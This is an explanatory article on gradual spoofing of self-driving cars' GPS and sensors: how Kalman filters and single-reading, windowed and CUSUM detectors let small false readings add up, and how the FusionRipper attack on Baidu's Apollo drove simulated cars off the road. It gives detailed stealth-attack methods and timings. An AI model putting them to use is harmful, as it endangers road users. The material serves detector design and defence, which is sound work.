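# Gradual attacks on driving sensors that stay below detection thresholds

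## How a driving system checks its sensors, and how small errors add up

A gradual attack on a driving system is a sequence of false sensor readings, each small enough to pass a check on its own, whose effects add up. Mohammadi, Ahmari and colleagues (2025), in *GPS Spoofing Attack Detection in Autonomous Vehicles Using Adaptive DBSCAN*, illustrate this with two ways of spoofing a car's GPS, which means feeding it false signals that it accepts as real. One attack shifts the car's GPS position by 10 m at once, and the other shifts it by 1 m ten times in the same direction. The 10 m jump is plainly inconsistent with the distance the car has driven, but a workable detector may have to allow errors of 1 m. As Mohammadi and colleagues point out, the usual detectors compare each data point separately with a fixed threshold, so ten steps that are each within the threshold raise no alarm.

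Whether the car ends up 10 m from where it should be depends on what happens to a false reading after the system accepts it. Some errors remain in the system and add to the next one, while others disappear before the next reading arrives.

### From the sensors to the steering

A self-driving car carries several kinds of sensor. A satellite receiver gives its position (GNSS is the general term for satellite positioning, and GPS is the American system). Inertial sensors measure acceleration and rate of turn, and wheel sensors measure speed. LiDAR measures distances with laser pulses, and radar with radio waves. Cameras supply images in which software finds lanes, signs and other road users. The car can also estimate its position from speed, heading and acceleration alone. This is called dead reckoning, and its errors grow with time because each new position is calculated from the last one.

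*SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a review of 121 papers on sensor attacks, describes the usual steps from these readings to the car's behaviour. Localization estimates where the car is, and perception estimates what is around it. Prediction estimates where other road users will go, planning chooses a path, and control turns that path into steering and braking. Each stage uses the previous stage's output, including any errors. The review excludes end-to-end driving models, which do not follow this modular design.

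Localization usually relies on sensor fusion, which combines several sensors into a single position estimate, but the mix differs between systems. *Drift with Devil* (Shen, Won and colleagues, 2020) studied the localization software of Apollo, Baidu's self-driving system. That software takes in a GPS position once a second, a position from matching LiDAR scans to a map five times a second, and inertial readings 200 times a second. Autoware, an open-source system, relies less on satellite positioning (GNSS). In the default setup described in its *Localization* documentation, the running estimate comes from LiDAR matching, inertial data and vehicle speed, and GNSS serves mainly to find the first position. A false GPS position received mid-drive would therefore affect the estimate much less in Autoware than in Apollo.

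### Prediction, residual and threshold

The standard tool for fusion is the Kalman filter, an algorithm that predicts the vehicle's state and corrects the prediction with each reading, weighted by uncertainty. Of 18 papers on fused localization that Shen and colleagues found at leading robotics conferences in 2018 and 2019, 14 used one. For a single quantity, say the car's sideways position on the road, the correction is one line, which Pei, Fussell and colleagues (2017), in *An Elementary Introduction to Kalman Filtering*, derive from the requirement that the result should have the smallest possible random error:

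new estimate = prediction + K × (reading − prediction)

The weight K, or Kalman gain, is the variance of the prediction divided by the sum of the variances of the prediction and the reading. (Variance is the square of the typical random error.) If the prediction and the GPS reading both have a typical error of 2 m, K is 4/(4 + 4), or one half, and the estimate moves halfway towards the reading. With a better receiver, whose typical error is 1 m, K rises to 4/5. K also rises when the prediction has a larger typical error, so a single reading then moves the estimate further.

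This formula does not account for systematic error, in which readings err persistently to one side. A gradual attack introduces this kind of error by design. Pei and colleagues note that averaging reduces random error but not systematic error, and that the usual Kalman filter assumes its sensors have no systematic error.

The bracketed term in the formula, reading minus prediction, is called the residual, and the system also uses it to check the reading. The standard check on a single reading, the chi-squared test, divides the squared residual by its expected variance and rejects the reading if the result is above a threshold. Shen and colleagues give 3.841 as the usual threshold. With both typical errors at 2 m, the expected variance is 8, so a residual passes if it is under about 5.5 m. The 10 m jump scores 12.5 and fails, while a first step of 1 m scores 0.125 and passes. Current software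 also uses tests of this type. According to ROS Index's *autoware_ekf_localizer* page, version 1.10.0 of Autoware's filter (September 2026) skips any input whose distance from the prediction, scaled by uncertainty, is over a set limit. Engineers include such tests to keep occasional wild measurements out of the estimate, rather than to catch an adversary who knows the limit.

A lower threshold would reject many genuine readings, because sensors are noisy even without an attack. The false-alarm rate is how often a detector alarms when there is no attack. *Tuning Windowed Chi-Squared Detectors for Sensor Attacks* (2017) defines it as the inverse of the average number of readings from one such alarm to the next. For one normally distributed quantity, a threshold of 3.841 gives a rate of 5%, or one false alarm in 20 readings, which is three a minute if GPS readings arrive once a second. That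 is tolerable if the filter just ignores the rejected readings, but unworkable if every alarm stops the car.

The designer also has to choose the threshold without knowing what attack will come. *Experimental evaluation of sensor attacks and defense mechanisms in feedback systems* (2021) explains that designers often choose the smallest threshold with an acceptable false-alarm rate. Mohammadi and colleagues used a simpler rule. They compared the distance covered according to GPS with the distance a model predicted from the in-vehicle sensors, and set the threshold at the largest difference in clean data, 1.79 m. With either method, a false reading that stays below the threshold cannot, on its own, be distinguished from noise.

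A detector can check each reading alone or take earlier readings into account. *A Physics-Based Attack Detection Technique in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) calls the first kind of test stateless and the second, which keeps track of past residuals, stateful. A windowed test sums or averages the residuals over a fixed number of recent readings, and a cumulative test (CUSUM) keeps a running sum of the amount by which they exceed a set allowance.

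### Errors in the estimator's memory

The Kalman filter has a memory, since every prediction starts from the previous estimate. Suppose that the prediction is otherwise perfect and leave noise aside. If a reading is wrong by b, the error e in the estimate changes like this:

new e = (1 − K) × old e + K × b

With K again at one half, a single false reading of 1 m puts the estimate out by 50 cm. If the next readings are correct, b is zero and the error halves each time, to 25 cm, then 12.5 cm, until it is too small to distinguish from the noise. A second false reading a minute later therefore has almost no remaining error to add to.

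If the false readings continue, each a metre further out than the last, and the system has no other source of position, its estimate follows them. After ten steps the estimate is 9 m from the true position, but the residual has stayed below 2 m, against a limit of 5.5 m. The residual stays small because the test compares each reading with the prediction, which has been moving along with the false readings. A check on displacement, like the one Mohammadi and colleagues began with, misses the same sequence because it compares each GPS position only with the one before, and that distance is wrong by the same metre every time, however large the total error.

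An independent reference, a second source of the same information that the attacker does not control, limits how much the errors add up. Shen and colleagues found that in Apollo the first false GPS reading could shift the estimate by at most 6 cm, and five LiDAR positions then arrived before the next GPS reading. If each LiDAR position removed half of the remaining error, one thirty-second of it would survive. The reference also makes the attack easier to detect. The estimate stays close to the truth while the false readings keep moving away, so the residual grows with every step. In the example above, the sixth reading would lie nearly 6 m from the prediction and fail even the single-reading test. This protection lasts only while the reference influences the estimate. Shen and colleagues also recorded periods when the filter began rejecting the LiDAR positions as outliers, and the errors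 then grew.

Zhang and colleagues, reviewing the wider literature, also conclude that fusion and tracking with Kalman filters correct intermittent faults, while sustained errors cause one wrong decision after another. Researchers have seldom tested this. Of the 59 attacks on object detection or localization in the review, only 4 targeted a system with sensor fusion.

*Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (2017) analyses zero-alarm attacks on cyber-physical systems (CPS), which are machines under computer control. In this worst-case model, the attacker keeps the detector's statistic exactly at its limit and so never triggers an alarm. The estimation error then stays bounded only if the system's spectral radius is below 1, which roughly means that the system's own dynamics shrink an error from one step to the next. Otherwise the error grows without limit.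 A car's position does not meet this condition, because a position error of one metre does not shrink by itself as the car drives on, so an outside source has to correct it.

### Errors in the car's motion

Small errors also add up in the motion of the physical car. *State Estimation* (Li, 2026) describes the bicycle model, a common simplification that treats a car as having one front and one rear wheel. The car's sideways speed is its forward speed times the sine of its heading, and its heading changes at a rate that depends on the steering angle. So heading is a running total of steering, and sideways position is a running total of heading. A small, constant steering error makes the heading error grow in proportion to time. The sideways error at first grows with the square of time, so it becomes about four times as large when the time doubles.

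Over very short times, however, an error barely moves the car. Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Dirty Road Can Attack*, studied automated lane centring, in which a camera finds the lane and software keeps the car in the middle of it. The vehicle limits how fast the steering angle can change. They calculate that even if one camera frame led the software to request a 90-degree turn, a car travelling at 45 mph would move at most 0.3 mm sideways before the next frame. An error must persist over many frames to move the car a distance that matters. Their attack is not strictly gradual, since individual frames could be badly wrong, but the car's motion is calculated the same way for small errors.

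A false GPS position moves the car in the opposite direction to the error. Suppose the car is in the centre of its lane and false GPS readings shift its estimated position half a metre to the right. The controller steers left until the estimate is back on the centre line, which leaves the real car half a metre too far to the left. Shen and colleagues build their analysis on this reversal. Apollo's controller makes corrections 100 times a second, so the estimated position should stay near the centre of the lane while the car itself drifts out of it. In the systems they describe, perception looks only for obstacles, and only localization is responsible for detecting that the car has left the road. With camera-based lane centring, the car moves in the same direction as the error, so if false data shift the detected lane to the right, the car steers right.

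### Errors in the detector's own baseline

Small errors can also build up in the detector itself. Because sensors age and conditions change, some detectors keep updating their baseline for normal readings. Mohammadi and colleagues propose an adaptive detector that recalculates a running mean and spread from each new reading it classes as normal. This keeps gross errors out of the baseline, but it lets in the false readings of a gradual attack, which are all small enough to pass as normal.

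Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, worked out how fast an attacker can move such a baseline. Their detector accepts any data point within a fixed radius of the average of past data, then includes that point in the average. They were studying computer networks, but the mathematics does not depend on that application. In the worst case, every false point lands just inside the limit and moves the centre a little further. If the detector's memory has a fixed length of n points, i false points move the centre by i/n radii. If it keeps all past data, the shift is at most the natural logarithm of 1 + i/n radii, because each new point has less effect on the average. Moving the centre by five radii therefore takes 5n false points in the first case and at least 147n in the second. Kloft and Laskov acknowledge that a detector that keeps all past data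 also hardly adapts to legitimate change.

They also found that the shift is limited when the attacker supplies only part of the data. If one point in ten is false, the centre of a fixed-length memory shifts by no more than about a ninth of a radius on average, however long the attack lasts. But during GPS spoofing, every reading from the receiver may be false, so this limit helps protect a car only if the baseline also uses data the attacker does not control.

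How much a gradual attack matters on the road therefore depends on three things. The first is whether a sequence of small false readings gets past the test that the car actually runs. The second is how much access to sensors, knowledge of the system and time near a moving car the attacker needs. The third is how much this changes when the detector also adds up residuals over time, much as the car adds up errors.

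## Single-reading, windowed and cumulative tests against a worst-case attacker

Engineers can test a detector by attacking it and counting the alarms, but the count depends on which attacks they choose. Control theorists often calculate instead how much damage a zero-alarm attacker, who never triggers the detector, can do. Carlos Murguia and Justin Ruths do this for a single-reading test and a cumulative test in *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks*. With Tunga, they add the windowed test in *Tuning Windowed Chi-Squared Detectors for Sensor Attacks*. Both papers use a chemical reactor as the example.

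### Three detectors and their thresholds

All three tests start from the number that the chi-squared test compares with its threshold. For a single quantity it is

z = r² / σ²

r is the residual and σ is its standard deviation without an attack. On clean data, z averages 1. With several sensors, z combines all their residuals into one number, allowing for correlations between them. Its average on clean data is then the number of sensors. If the noise is normally distributed, z follows the chi-squared distribution, which gives the standard test its name.

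The designer sets α, the threshold of the single-reading test, to the value that a chi-squared variable exceeds with probability equal to the chosen false-alarm rate. For one quantity, α rises from 3.84 at a rate of 5% to 19.5 at a rate of 1 in 100,000.

The windowed test adds up the last ℓ values of z and compares the sum with a threshold β:

w = sum of z over the last ℓ readings

The sum of independent chi-squared variables is also chi-squared, so β comes from the same tables. For one quantity, ten readings and a 5% rate, β is 18.3, or 1.83 per reading. That is less than half the single-reading threshold, because a sum of ten noisy values varies less, relative to its size, than one value does. As the window gets longer, the threshold per reading approaches the clean average of 1. With windows, the false-alarm rate is the share of readings with an alarm, not the number of separate incidents,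 because consecutive windows share most of their readings and false alarms come in clusters.

The cumulative test, CUSUM, keeps a running sum S:

S = max(0, S + z − b)

The cumulative test raises an alarm when its running sum S passes a threshold τ, then resets S to zero. E. S. Page proposed it in 1954, and it amounts to repeating Abraham Wald's earlier sequential test, which collects evidence until there is enough for a decision. The allowance b stops S from growing on clean data. Murguia and Ruths prove that b is large enough if it exceeds the number of sensors. In their simulations, S drifted upwards without limit when b was 5% below that number, but not when it was 5% above.

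Murguia and Ruths approximate τ numerically, because no exact formula gives it. They divide the range from 0 to τ into small intervals and calculate how likely one clean reading is to move S from each interval to each other one. These probabilities give the average number of readings before a false alarm, and they adjust τ until that average matches the target. For the reactor, which has three sensors, thresholds meant to give false alarm rates of 10% and 2% gave 9.0% and 2.0% in simulation. At the 2% rate, τ was 12.3 with b just above its minimum, but only 4.1 with b at twice the minimum. For a given false alarm rate, a smaller allowance therefore requires a higher threshold.

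### What the attacker can do without an alarm

The analysis assumes an attacker who knows the system's dynamics, the filter and the detector, sees the true readings in real time, and can change every sensor's output. *A Comparison of Stealthy Sensor Attacks on Control Systems* (Hashemi, Murguia and Ruths, 2017) compares this assumption to designing a building for a thousand-year earthquake. If the damage this attacker can do is acceptable, so is the damage from any weaker attacker.

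An attacker who knows the filter's prediction and controls the reading can set the residual r to any value. The genuine reading then no longer corrects the estimate. For a quantity with no dynamics of its own, each false reading changes the error by the Kalman gain K times r, so the damage depends on how large a residual the detector lets through repeatedly.

Under the single-reading test, z can equal α at every reading, so the residual can be √α standard deviations each time. Under the windowed test, the squares in any window must add up to no more than β. For a given sum of squares, equal residuals have the largest total, so in the long run the attacker does best with √(β/ℓ) standard deviations at every reading. With the ten-reading window, that comes to 13.5 standard deviations per window, while a single large residual per window would contribute only 4.3. (The formula that Tunga and colleagues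 print for this attack divides by ℓ instead of √ℓ, which would use only a fraction of the allowed sum. The square root is what their own constraint requires.)

Under CUSUM, S does not change when z equals b. The attacker can therefore make an initial larger push that raises S to its threshold, then hold the residual at √b standard deviations indefinitely. To size that push correctly, the attacker must know the current value of S, which depends on the readings since the detector last started from zero and is not sent over the system's network. Murguia and Ruths consider this a practical security advantage of CUSUM, although their worst-case attacker also knows S.

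The long-run damage under the single-reading test is thus √(α/b) times the damage under CUSUM. With two sensors, b near its minimum of 2, and false-alarm rates between 1% and 10%, this ratio is between 1.5 and 2.1. Murguia and Ruths write that the ratio is at least 2, which fits α/b but not the √(α/b) in their own result.

In the reactor simulation, both detectors had a 2% false-alarm rate, with α at 9.83 and b at 6. The limit on the estimation error was 1.28 times as high with the single-reading test as with CUSUM. CUSUM's advantage is this small partly because b was twice its minimum. With b close to 3, the same formula gives a ratio of about 1.8.

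Tunga and colleagues compared four detectors on a version of the reactor, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. The single-reading test allowed the largest deviation. Going by their thresholds, a four-reading window reduces that deviation by 18%, a fifty-reading window by 32% and CUSUM by 38%. They prove that the windowed result converges to the CUSUM result as the window grows, if b equals the number of sensors. The choice of detector made less difference than how the attacker divided the false data among the sensors. An attack on the most damaging combination of sensors caused 163% more deviation than one that treated all three alike.

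### Why a position error has no limit

The bounds on damage in both papers hold for the reactor because its spectral radius is below 1. In Murguia and Ruths's version of the reactor, the slowest-decaying part of an error shrinks by about 7% each step. If an attacker adds the same amount to it at every step, the total approaches that amount times 1 + 0.93 + 0.93² + …, or about 15 times the amount. The detector determines the size of each addition, and so the level at which the error settles.

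If only the attacked sensor corrects a car's position estimate, the factor is 1 instead of 0.93. The estimate is then an integrator, which adds up its inputs without discounting older ones. After N readings the error is N × K × r, and it keeps growing. A stricter detector makes r smaller, which slows the attack but does not limit how large the error can become.

In practice, the success of an attack on a car therefore depends on whether the attacker can keep it up for long enough before something else corrects the position.

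### A worked example

Suppose a filter has a gain of 0.1, a GPS reading arrives once a second, and the residual has a standard deviation of 0.5 m without an attack. No other sensor corrects the position, and the steering follows the estimate perfectly, so any error in the estimate moves the real car off course by the same distance. The car leaves the road when it is 0.895 m off course, a figure from Shen and colleagues' study of Apollo. A residual of one standard deviation moves the estimate by 0.1 × 0.5 m, or 5 cm, so the attacker needs residuals that add up to 17.9 standard deviations.

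At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the single-reading test allows 1.96 standard deviations per reading, so the car drifts 9.8 cm a second and leaves the road after about 9 seconds. The other two tests also use past readings, which slows the drift. The ten-reading window allows 1.35 standard deviations, and the car leaves the road after about 13 seconds. CUSUM with b just above 1 allows about 1.0 and extends the time to about 18 seconds, which is still short, though about double the time under the single-reading test.

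A more practical false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 means one false alarm in about 28 hours of driving. The single-reading threshold has to rise steeply to reach that rate, which shortens the attack to only 4 seconds. The windowed test's threshold per reading rises much less, and the CUSUM allowance does not have to rise at all.

| Detector | Residual allowed at 5% | Time to leave the road | Residual allowed at 1 in 100,000 | Time to leave the road |
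|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reading | 1.96 σ | 9 s | 4.42 σ | 4 s |
| Ten-reading window | 1.35 σ | 13 s | 2.03 σ | 9 s |
| CUSUM, b near 1 (long-run rate) | 1.0 σ | 18 s | 1.0 σ | 18 s |

In the long run, CUSUM slows the attack by a factor of 2 when false alarms are frequent and by more than 4 when they are rare.

But a car less than a metre from the edge of the road may leave it before long-run behaviour matters. At the start of the attack, the attacker can use up the gap between S and its threshold τ. A standard approximation, which treats S as a continuous random motion, gives a τ of about 4 for b = 1.05 and a 5% rate. Using up the gap then shortens the attack by about two seconds. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, the same approximation gives a τ of more than 100. Four large false readings could then take the car off the road without an alarm, so CUSUM would be no better than the single-reading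 test.

A larger allowance lowers τ. With b = 2, the long-run time falls from 18 to 13 seconds. But τ must still be at least 17.5 to keep single clean readings from setting off the alarm too often, and a τ that large cuts the time to 9 seconds or less. This is still about twice the protection of the single-reading test and roughly the same as that of the ten-reading window.

A window can also be too long. At a 5% rate, a window of 100 readings has a long-run time of 16 seconds. But when the attack begins, the window is full of clean readings that add up to about 100, and the threshold is 124. An attacker who uses this difference early needs less than 10 seconds. The designer therefore has to match the detector's memory to the length of the attack it should stop. *Optimization-based attack against control systems with CUSUM-based anomaly detection* investigates how the duration of an attack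 affects its impact.

### Squared residuals lose the direction

All three tests square the residual, which removes its sign. In the example, residuals of +0.5 m and −0.5 m both give z = 1. Genuine residuals fall on both sides of zero and largely cancel out, while the attacker's all push the car the same way. If every residual is exactly one standard deviation to the right, z has the same average as it does for clean noise, and CUSUM with b above 1 never rises. Yet with clean noise, ten residuals in a row would fall on the same side only about once in 500 tries.

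A test that keeps the sign can use this. Suppose the detector averages the signed residuals over N readings. Without an attack the average is close to zero, with a typical error of σ/√N, known as the standard error. If the detector raises an alarm at c standard errors, a constant bias r stays hidden only if

r ≤ c × σ / √N

Over N readings this bias moves the estimate by N × K × r, so the largest hidden displacement is

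K × c × σ × √N

The displacement now grows with the square root of time, so pushing the car twice as far takes four times as long. In the example, a limit of three standard errors allows a displacement of 0.15 × √N metres, and the car leaves the road after about 36 seconds. A single-reading test with a limit of three standard deviations would allow 0.15 × N metres, and the car would leave the road after 6 seconds. At a false-alarm rate of 5% per test, these times are 83 and 9 seconds, and at 1 in 100,000 they are 16 and 4 seconds.

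Earlier theory indicates that the square root applies beyond this test. Murguia and Ruths cite 2014 and 2015 work by Bai, Gupta and Pasqualetti on how far an attacker can shift an estimate while staying hidden from any detection procedure. Its measure of stealth is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which expresses how easily an observer can tell two probability distributions apart. For a constant bias in independent, normally distributed residuals, each reading adds r²/(2σ²) to the divergence. An attacker who wants to keep the total below a fixed level over N readings must therefore shrink the bias in proportion to 1/√N, and a better detector cannot change that rate for this kind of attack.

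The figure of 36 seconds depends on three assumptions, none of which fully holds in real driving. One is that the designer knows the noise exactly, including that its average is zero. A healthy receiver that is persistently off by 20 cm in one direction can produce the same average residual as an attack.

Another assumption is that the residuals are independent. If consecutive residuals have a correlation of 0.5, and the correlation halves with each further step, their average varies much more. The designer then has to raise the limit to keep the same false-alarm rate, and the time falls from 36 to about 13 seconds.

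The calculation also assumes a fixed horizon that matches the length of the attack. A 36-reading test limits the sum of the residuals to 18 standard deviations, however quickly the sum grows. The attacker could reach the required 17.9 in about 9 seconds and still pass a single-reading test set at 5%. To prevent this, the designer must run tests over several horizons at once, and each one adds false alarms. The detector also cannot apply the same limit after every reading for as long as the car drives, because clean noise will eventually cross any fixed number of standard errors (the law of the iterated logarithm).

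Detectors that check the signs of residuals already exist. *Detection of Hidden Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021), for example, proposes tests for whether residuals' signs and sizes are as random as they should be.

### Attacks that keep the normal alarm rate

A zero-alarm attack also stops the false alarms. At a false-alarm rate of 5% and one reading a second, two minutes without an alarm would happen by chance only about once in 500 times, so an operator might notice. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, hours without an alarm are normal and give no sign of an attack.

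A more careful attacker would trigger alarms at the detector's usual rate, which *On Reachable Sets of Hidden CPS Sensor Attacks* (2017) calls a hidden attack. If a single-reading test has a 5% false-alarm rate, 95% of the attacker's false readings must stay within the threshold, but the other 5% can exceed it. Hashemi and colleagues point out that these can be as wrong as the attacker likes, because the test records only that a reading exceeded the threshold, not by how much. The possible damage therefore has no upper bound, even in a stable system.

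In a simulated system with two sensors and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the range of states the attacker could reach was not distinctly larger than under a zero-alarm attack when the readings above the threshold had a z of up to twice the threshold. The range was distinctly larger when z was 10 or 100 times the threshold. In the worked example, a reading with z at 10 times the threshold would move the car by 31 cm at once, and one at 100 times would move it by 98 cm, enough to leave the road.

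This result assumes that the filter still uses a reading that has raised an alarm. Autoware's filter skips such readings, so they would have no effect on the estimate. An attacker who matched the alarm rate against such a filter would lose a little time, because about one false reading in 20 would be skipped. Hidden attacks are a serious threat mainly to systems that log alarms, or wait for several of them, while the filter keeps using the readings. A second, much higher limit on z would also remove the unlimited part of the damage.

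Even "hidden" worst-case attacks can look unnatural. A full-strength zero-alarm attack holds z exactly at the threshold at every reading, while genuine noise makes z fluctuate, mostly below 1. In *Practical detectors to identify worst-case attacks*, Umsonst, Hashemi and colleagues (2022) observe that a person could often spot such patterns by eye, but that nobody can watch every variable of a large system. They propose additional detectors to do this automatically. An attacker can respond by imitating noise more closely, but each new condition the attack must meet limits how far it can push in one direction.

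### Measuring damage against false alarms

The usual way to compare detectors is to plot the share of attacks they catch against their false-alarm rate. That does not work for an attacker who adapts to every threshold, since the share caught is zero by definition. Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016), in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, instead proposed plotting the largest deviation per unit of time that an undetected attack can cause against the expected time between false alarms. The better detector allows less deviation for the same time between false alarms. In the worked example, lengthening that time from 20 seconds to 28 hours raises the permitted drift from 9.8 to 22 cm a second for the single-reading test, and from 6.8 to 10 cm a second for the ten-reading window.

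Urbina and colleagues prefer the time between false alarms to a false-alarm percentage because the percentage means little unless one knows how often the detector makes a decision. Most of the research they surveyed used tests without memory.

One of their experiments used a tank in a water-treatment testbed. The tank's level is an integrator, much like the car's position, because it equals the previous level plus the inflow minus the outflow. The attacker made the reported level rise more slowly than the real one, so that the inlet stayed open too long. The controller closed the inlet at a reported level of 0.8 m, and the tank overflowed at 1.1 m, so the attacker needed to build up an error of 30 cm before the reported level reached 0.8 m. The researchers ran 20 undetected attacks, which lasted 40 minutes on average. With a single-reading test, the tank overflowed unless they set the threshold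 so low that false alarms were very frequent. With CUSUM, they could prevent a spill with one false alarm every 170 minutes.

The detector could protect the tank because the attack had a time limit, even though the error could in principle grow indefinitely. If the false level rose too slowly, it would raise an alarm, and once it reached 0.8 m, the inlet closed. On the road, a position correction from another sensor could similarly limit how long an attack lasts, but a car that relies only on the attacked sensor has no such limit.

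Another experiment on the testbed shows that ordinary attack tests can be misleading. The researchers first used simple attacks on the control of the water's acidity, and a simple linear model with a cumulative test caught them all. They then let the attacker adapt. An undetected attack could now make the water acidic enough to damage equipment in less than three minutes against a more detailed linear model, compared with more than five minutes against the best nonlinear model. Both detectors had memory, so the difference came from the quality of the predictions. A more accurate model leaves smaller residuals on clean data, so the designer can set tighter limits.

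CUSUM also did better than the single-reading test on data from a large working water facility and in simulations of a power grid. In the grid simulations, the single-reading test did better only when false alarms were about two seconds apart, which no operator would accept. The evidence that memory helps detectors is therefore fairly consistent across these systems. However, the version of CUSUM that Urbina and colleagues used sums the absolute values of the residuals, so it too ignores their direction.

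In the grid simulations, a controller that responds to accumulated error undid the lasting effect of false commands to the equipment, but it made no difference to the lasting effect of false sensor data. Such a controller calculates the error from the sensor readings, so false readings hide the real error. In the data from the water facility, it helped to predict each signal from a second, closely correlated one. This reduced the deviation that an attacker who controlled only one of the two signals could cause, under both the single-reading test and CUSUM.

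## False GPS positions in a self-driving car's combined localization

If a second sensor keeps correcting the position estimate, errors from false GPS readings should not accumulate. Many researchers therefore regarded sensor fusion as a practical defence against GPS spoofing. In 2020, Shen and colleagues tested this on the localization filter in Baidu's Apollo. Baidu had used the filter in a fleet of cars and reported an error of about 5 cm. It was the only production-grade filter of this kind that was publicly available.

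The belief was partly right. In most ten-second periods, even the most damaging false GPS readings the researchers could find did not take the car off the road. But in some periods, GPS readings came to dominate the position estimate, and the error grew to several metres.

### How far the car has to move

Shen and colleagues first worked out how far sideways a car must move before it is in danger. They used American design guidelines for lanes and road shoulders, and the width of Apollo's reference car, about 2.1 m including mirrors.

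| Position of the car | Local road | Highway |
|---|---|---|
| Touches the lane line | 0.295 m | 0.745 m |
| Has left the road | 0.895 m | 1.945 m |
| Is entirely in the next lane | 2.405 m | 2.855 m |

The local figures assume a narrow lane of 2.7 m, which leaves the car less than 30 cm to spare on each side. Ordinary GPS errors can be larger than that when buildings reflect the signals.

### The largest error in ten seconds

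Baidu publishes the filter only as a compiled program, so Shen and colleagues could not calculate the worst case from its equations. They ran the filter on recorded sensor data and searched in ten-second windows, each containing ten GPS readings. At each reading, they tried a range of false positions and kept the one that moved the filter's estimate furthest. Choosing the largest shift at each reading does not always produce the largest shift over all ten, so the result estimates the upper bound without proving it. The search also assumes that the attacker can see how the filter responds, which is not possible for someone following the car.

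They ran the search on a four-minute recording of a real drive in Sunnyvale, California, and on synthetic data for a car on a straight road at a constant 45 mph. In the synthetic data, every LiDAR position and every genuine GPS position was exactly right.

In the noise-free data, the error never exceeded 7.6 cm in any ten-second window. In 76% of the windows from the real recording, the error stayed below the 0.895 m needed to leave a local road, but in 14% it exceeded 2 m. The same filter processed both datasets, so the difference came from the data, and the researchers attribute it to sensor noise and inaccuracies in LiDAR matching.

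### Why LiDAR usually cancels the error

Shen and colleagues trace an error through the filter from one false GPS reading to the next. Let d be the distance between the false GPS position and the true one, e the resulting error in the position estimate, and K_G and K_L the Kalman gains for GPS and LiDAR. The first false reading makes e equal to K_G × d, and the inertial sensors carry that error forward. A correct LiDAR position then removes a fraction K_L of the error, leaving (1 − K_L) × K_G × d.

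Shen and colleagues derive this for a single LiDAR position between two GPS readings. Apollo receives five, so the remaining error shrinks by the same factor five times. After the next false reading, the error is

new e = (1 − K_G) × (1 − K_L)⁵ × old e + K_G × d

As an illustration, suppose K_L is 0.3 and K_G is 0.05. Five LiDAR positions then remove 83% of the error before the next GPS reading. If the attacker keeps repeating the same false offset d, the error settles at 6% of d, so a GPS position that is off by 1 m moves the car by 6 cm. The attacker cannot make up for this with a much larger d, because the chi-squared test would reject the reading.

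The noise-free data are consistent with this. One false reading could shift the estimate by at most about 6 cm, and ten could shift it by 7.6 cm, so the last nine added only about 1.6 cm.

### How GPS takes over

The gains change as the car drives. The LiDAR software reports an uncertainty with each position, which rises when the scan matches the map poorly, for example in rain or where the map is out of date. The filter then gives LiDAR less weight. The filter's own estimate also becomes less certain, so it gives GPS more weight. If K_L falls to 0.05 and K_G rises to 0.3, the error settles at 65% of d instead of 6%, by the same equation.

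At this point the outlier test starts to help the attacker, because the filter applies it to LiDAR as well as GPS. Once false GPS readings have moved the prediction, correct LiDAR positions lie far from it and can be rejected as outliers. If LiDAR positions typically differ from the prediction by 20 cm, the standard threshold rejects them when the estimate is off by about 39 cm.

A Kalman filter calculates its uncertainty from the stated accuracy of each reading, not from the reading itself, so the uncertainty does not show that a GPS position is false. A false reading that passes the filter's test lowers the uncertainty as much as a true one would, which also narrows the range in which the filter accepts LiDAR readings.

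Once the filter rejects LiDAR, the position estimate follows GPS alone, with nothing to correct it. Shen and colleagues call this the take-over effect. They found it in every window of the real recording where the error exceeded 2 m. The filter's test values showed LiDAR becoming an outlier in the later part of these windows, and the error grew much as it did when they removed LiDAR from the noise-free data.

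The deviation grows exponentially after take-over, so the attack is gradual only at first. In all the windows where it passed 3 m, the growing part of the fitted curve doubled in less than three seconds. This is faster than the steady drift that a residual limit allows in a filter that tracks only position, probably because Apollo's filter also estimates velocity. A false reading can shift the velocity estimate too, which by itself moves the next prediction further in the wrong direction.

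Shen and colleagues compared windows with and without take-over to find out what makes it possible. Take-over was most strongly linked to the filter's uncertainty at the start (odds ratio 21) and the uncertainty reported by the LiDAR software (odds ratio 12). The distance between the LiDAR position and the estimate had a weaker link, and the inertial readings had no statistically significant one. The researchers concluded that take-over happens when the filter's uncertainty about its position is relatively high.

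### How often the attack succeeded

An attacker outside the car cannot see how uncertain the filter's position estimate is. FusionRipper, the attack that Shen and colleagues designed, therefore starts with a small, constant false GPS offset and increases it only when the car's drift suggests that the estimate has become uncertain.

The researchers tested the attack on six recordings of real drives, one from Apollo and five from the public KAIST Complex Urban dataset. When the attack could last two minutes, it reached the off-road distance from at least 97% of the starting points in every recording, and the oncoming-lane distance from at least 91.3%. It needed less than 35 seconds on average. When the attack was limited to 30 seconds, its average success rate was still above 75% for both goals.

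These rates depend on attack settings chosen for each recording after the fact. With settings chosen using other recordings, the averages fell to 84.2% and 80.7%. The attacker must also follow the car and know its position precisely throughout.

Both stages were necessary for the attack's high success rate. On the Apollo recording, the full attack reached the off-road distance in 98% of cases, compared with 14.1% for the constant offset alone, 10.1% for the growing offset alone, and 3.7% for random false positions. Small, persistent errors can sometimes take a car off the road alone, but in this study they mainly revealed when a faster attack would work.

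The KAIST recordings came without the map that Apollo's LiDAR software needs, so the researchers used the true position in place of each LiDAR position and gave it a constant, typical uncertainty. They point out that this should make the attack harder, but it still succeeded from more than 90% of starting points. Poor LiDAR matching therefore cannot be the whole explanation for take-over. Unlike the noise-free data, these recordings contained real GPS and inertial measurements and real changes in the car's motion.

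Most of the tests assumed that the car would move by the same distance as the error in its position estimate. Shen and colleagues also ran Apollo's steering software on the Apollo recording and calculated how the sensor readings would change as the car responded. With this method, the attack's success rate was 97.0% for making the car leave the road and 93.9% for making it enter the oncoming lane. In a simulator with the complete Apollo system, the car hit a barrier in one scenario and a stop sign in another. The project page, *FusionRipper*, gives the car's speed in the simulator as only 1 m/s and confirms that the team did not test the attack on a real car.

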